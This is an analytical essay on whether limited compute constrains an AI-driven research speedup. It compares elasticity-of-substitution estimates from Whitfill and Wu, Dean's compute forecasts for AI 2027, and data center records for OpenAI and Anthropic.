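Hardware can't respond as fast as software. The largest sites take one to several years to build, so most of those that will operate in 2027 are already under construction. Suppose that in July 2027 an AI system found a way to halve construction times. A two-year project started that month would then finish in July 2028, so the discovery would add almost nothing to capacity in 2027.

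Chip production is also hard to speed up. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected memory and packaging to limit growth in production to a factor of 1.65 a year. With better chip designs as well, Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow faster, by a factor of 2.25 a year. Dean expected AI help with chip design to add only a small gain by the end of 2027.

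This limits the world's total fairly firmly, but limits a single company much less. Dean expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year. In a year when the world's stock grew 2.25-fold, that company's compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold. If it also raised the part used for research from 50% to 80%, its research compute would grow 5.4-fold. Such changes can happen quickly, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 showed.

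In a scenario with much faster progress than that, the rest has to come from better software. Whether it can depends on how well research labor, human or AI, can replace the compute needed for experiments.

### Can research labor replace compute?

Some people think more research labor could make up for limited computing capacity, because researchers could choose experiments more carefully or test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. Skeptics reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at full scale, and that a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had to share the same chips.

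Economists often describe such a trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the effective research effort, K is research compute and L is research labor. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where F = K^γ × L^(1−γ) replaces it.

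The table shows how much research effort grows when labor increases and compute stays the same. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No ceiling |
| 0.893 | 2.9× | 7.3× | About 325× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.1 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× |

A hundredfold increase in labor makes research 35 times as effective if labor substitutes easily for compute, but less than 10% more effective if it substitutes very poorly. In theory, compute imposes a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. But at σ = 0.893 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for the first few years, so an estimate just below 1 doesn't rule out very fast progress.

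Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this function with an equation for improvements in algorithms:

Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is below 1, each doubling of quality takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, because adding researchers can make each one less productive. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so a higher A increases L.

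With compute fixed, the conditions for explosive growth are:

- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1, if σ equals 1
- φ > 1, if σ is below 1

For example, suppose φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5. The sum is 1.2 when σ is above 1, which is enough for an explosion. It is 0.85 when σ equals 1, and 0.5 when σ is below 1, because then only φ counts. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that φ exceeds 1, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

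### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

The first model gave σ = 2.58. At that value, if pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company would use about 380 times as much research compute per employee.

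The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. This model gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all. The two models thus support opposite conclusions about whether a software-only explosion is possible, even though they use data from the same companies and years.

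Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose changes the model is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that the second model's result could be badly wrong.

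The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative calculation lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.893, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one is below the critical value of 1. Using only data from 2020 onward gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with a value below 1.

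Earlier work often assumed a value for σ instead of estimating it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, assumed σ = 1 in its main model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes older forecasts that treat compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers as separate inputs. The distinction matters because a company could have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers but too few for their experiments.

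### AI 2027 and the recorded sites

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its compute assumptions can now be compared with later estimates.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
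| Chips made in 2026 | 25 million H100e from all makers | 23 million from Nvidia alone |
| AI data center power in 2026 | 29 GW | 25–65 GW |
| Leading company in 2025 | 1 million H100e on average | OpenAI grew from 0.39 to 1.7 million |
| Leading company at the end of 2027 | About 10 GW | OpenAI's internal forecast is "low double-digit" GW |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was close, but his forecast for chip production in 2026 looks too low. He estimated that Nvidia made up about 60% of the market in 2023 and 2024. If that were still true, production in 2026 would be about 38 million H100e, roughly 50% more than he predicted.

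The power estimate comes from dividing the 19.6 GW at Epoch AI's 96 sites by the database's coverage of 30% to 79%. This is crude, because coverage is measured in compute and the missing sites may use more power per unit of compute. Another reason to think Dean's power figure was too low is that he assumed data centers would need about 700 W per H100e in 2026, while Colossus 2 needs about 850 W of IT power alone.

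Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is 10 GW. The known construction sites only partly support that forecast. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Stargate's American sites had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and should exceed 9 GW by 2029. To reach 10 GW by 2027, OpenAI would need a lot of capacity from other suppliers.

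Dean also expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027. That equals 10 to 14 sites the size of Colossus 2, using Epoch AI's latest and highest estimate of that site's capacity. The largest planned sites would each have 2 to 4 million H100e around then. The forecast can therefore come true only if one company controls many of the world's largest data centers, or a great many smaller ones.

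Agreement among forecasts isn't always independent support for these numbers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for instance, relies heavily on Dean's projections.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They now think AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

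The update is based mainly on the pace of research. It extrapolates recent trends and runs the group's existing model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. A simple extrapolation assumes that the compute growth behind the recent pace will continue. That seems reasonable for 2027 because so many data center sites are well advanced.

Facility records can help test whether hardware explains some of the speedup. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Since then, growth at New Carlisle, the Lake Mariner site and the lease of Colossus 1 have apparently added about 0.9 million, not counting its part of Colossus 2. Large increases like this are normal for a leading AI company. OpenAI's compute, for example, quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic's additions alone therefore don't explain why progress would be faster than before.

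If the factor of 1.7 is right, it is also evidence about σ. With the equal weights used above, extra labor could produce a factor of at most 1.1 at σ = 0.1. Reaching 1.7 would take 5.7 times the labor at σ = 0.5 and 2.5 times at σ = 2.58. Very low substitution therefore looks unlikely, unless AI is also making each experiment more informative. But the estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the low end would fit a much smaller effect from AI.

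### How companies use the chips

The dispute over substitution is about *research* compute, which nobody can measure from outside a building. Even with a power meter that can detect a large training run, it would be hard to tell small experiments from customer requests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development (including training) and serving users, but it based that estimate on reported figures, not on observations of OpenAI's data centers.

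Even the sources that offer a finer split disagree on the ratio of research compute to training compute. For OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu use a ratio of one to three, while Dean estimates 4% for experiments and 40% for training, a ratio of one to ten. Dean counts another 20% separately, for generating training data. If that belongs with research, his ratio rises to six to ten.

In Dean's scenario, compute for experiments grows mostly because the leading company devotes a larger share of its compute to them. That share rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, while the company's total compute grows from 4 to 15 million H100e. Compute for experiments therefore rises from 240,000 to 5.25 million H100e, a factor of about 22, although total compute less than quadruples. Even perfect tracking of every data center would reveal only the increase in total compute.

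Better algorithms are invisible from outside for a similar reason. They let a company train a more capable model with the same chips and power draw.
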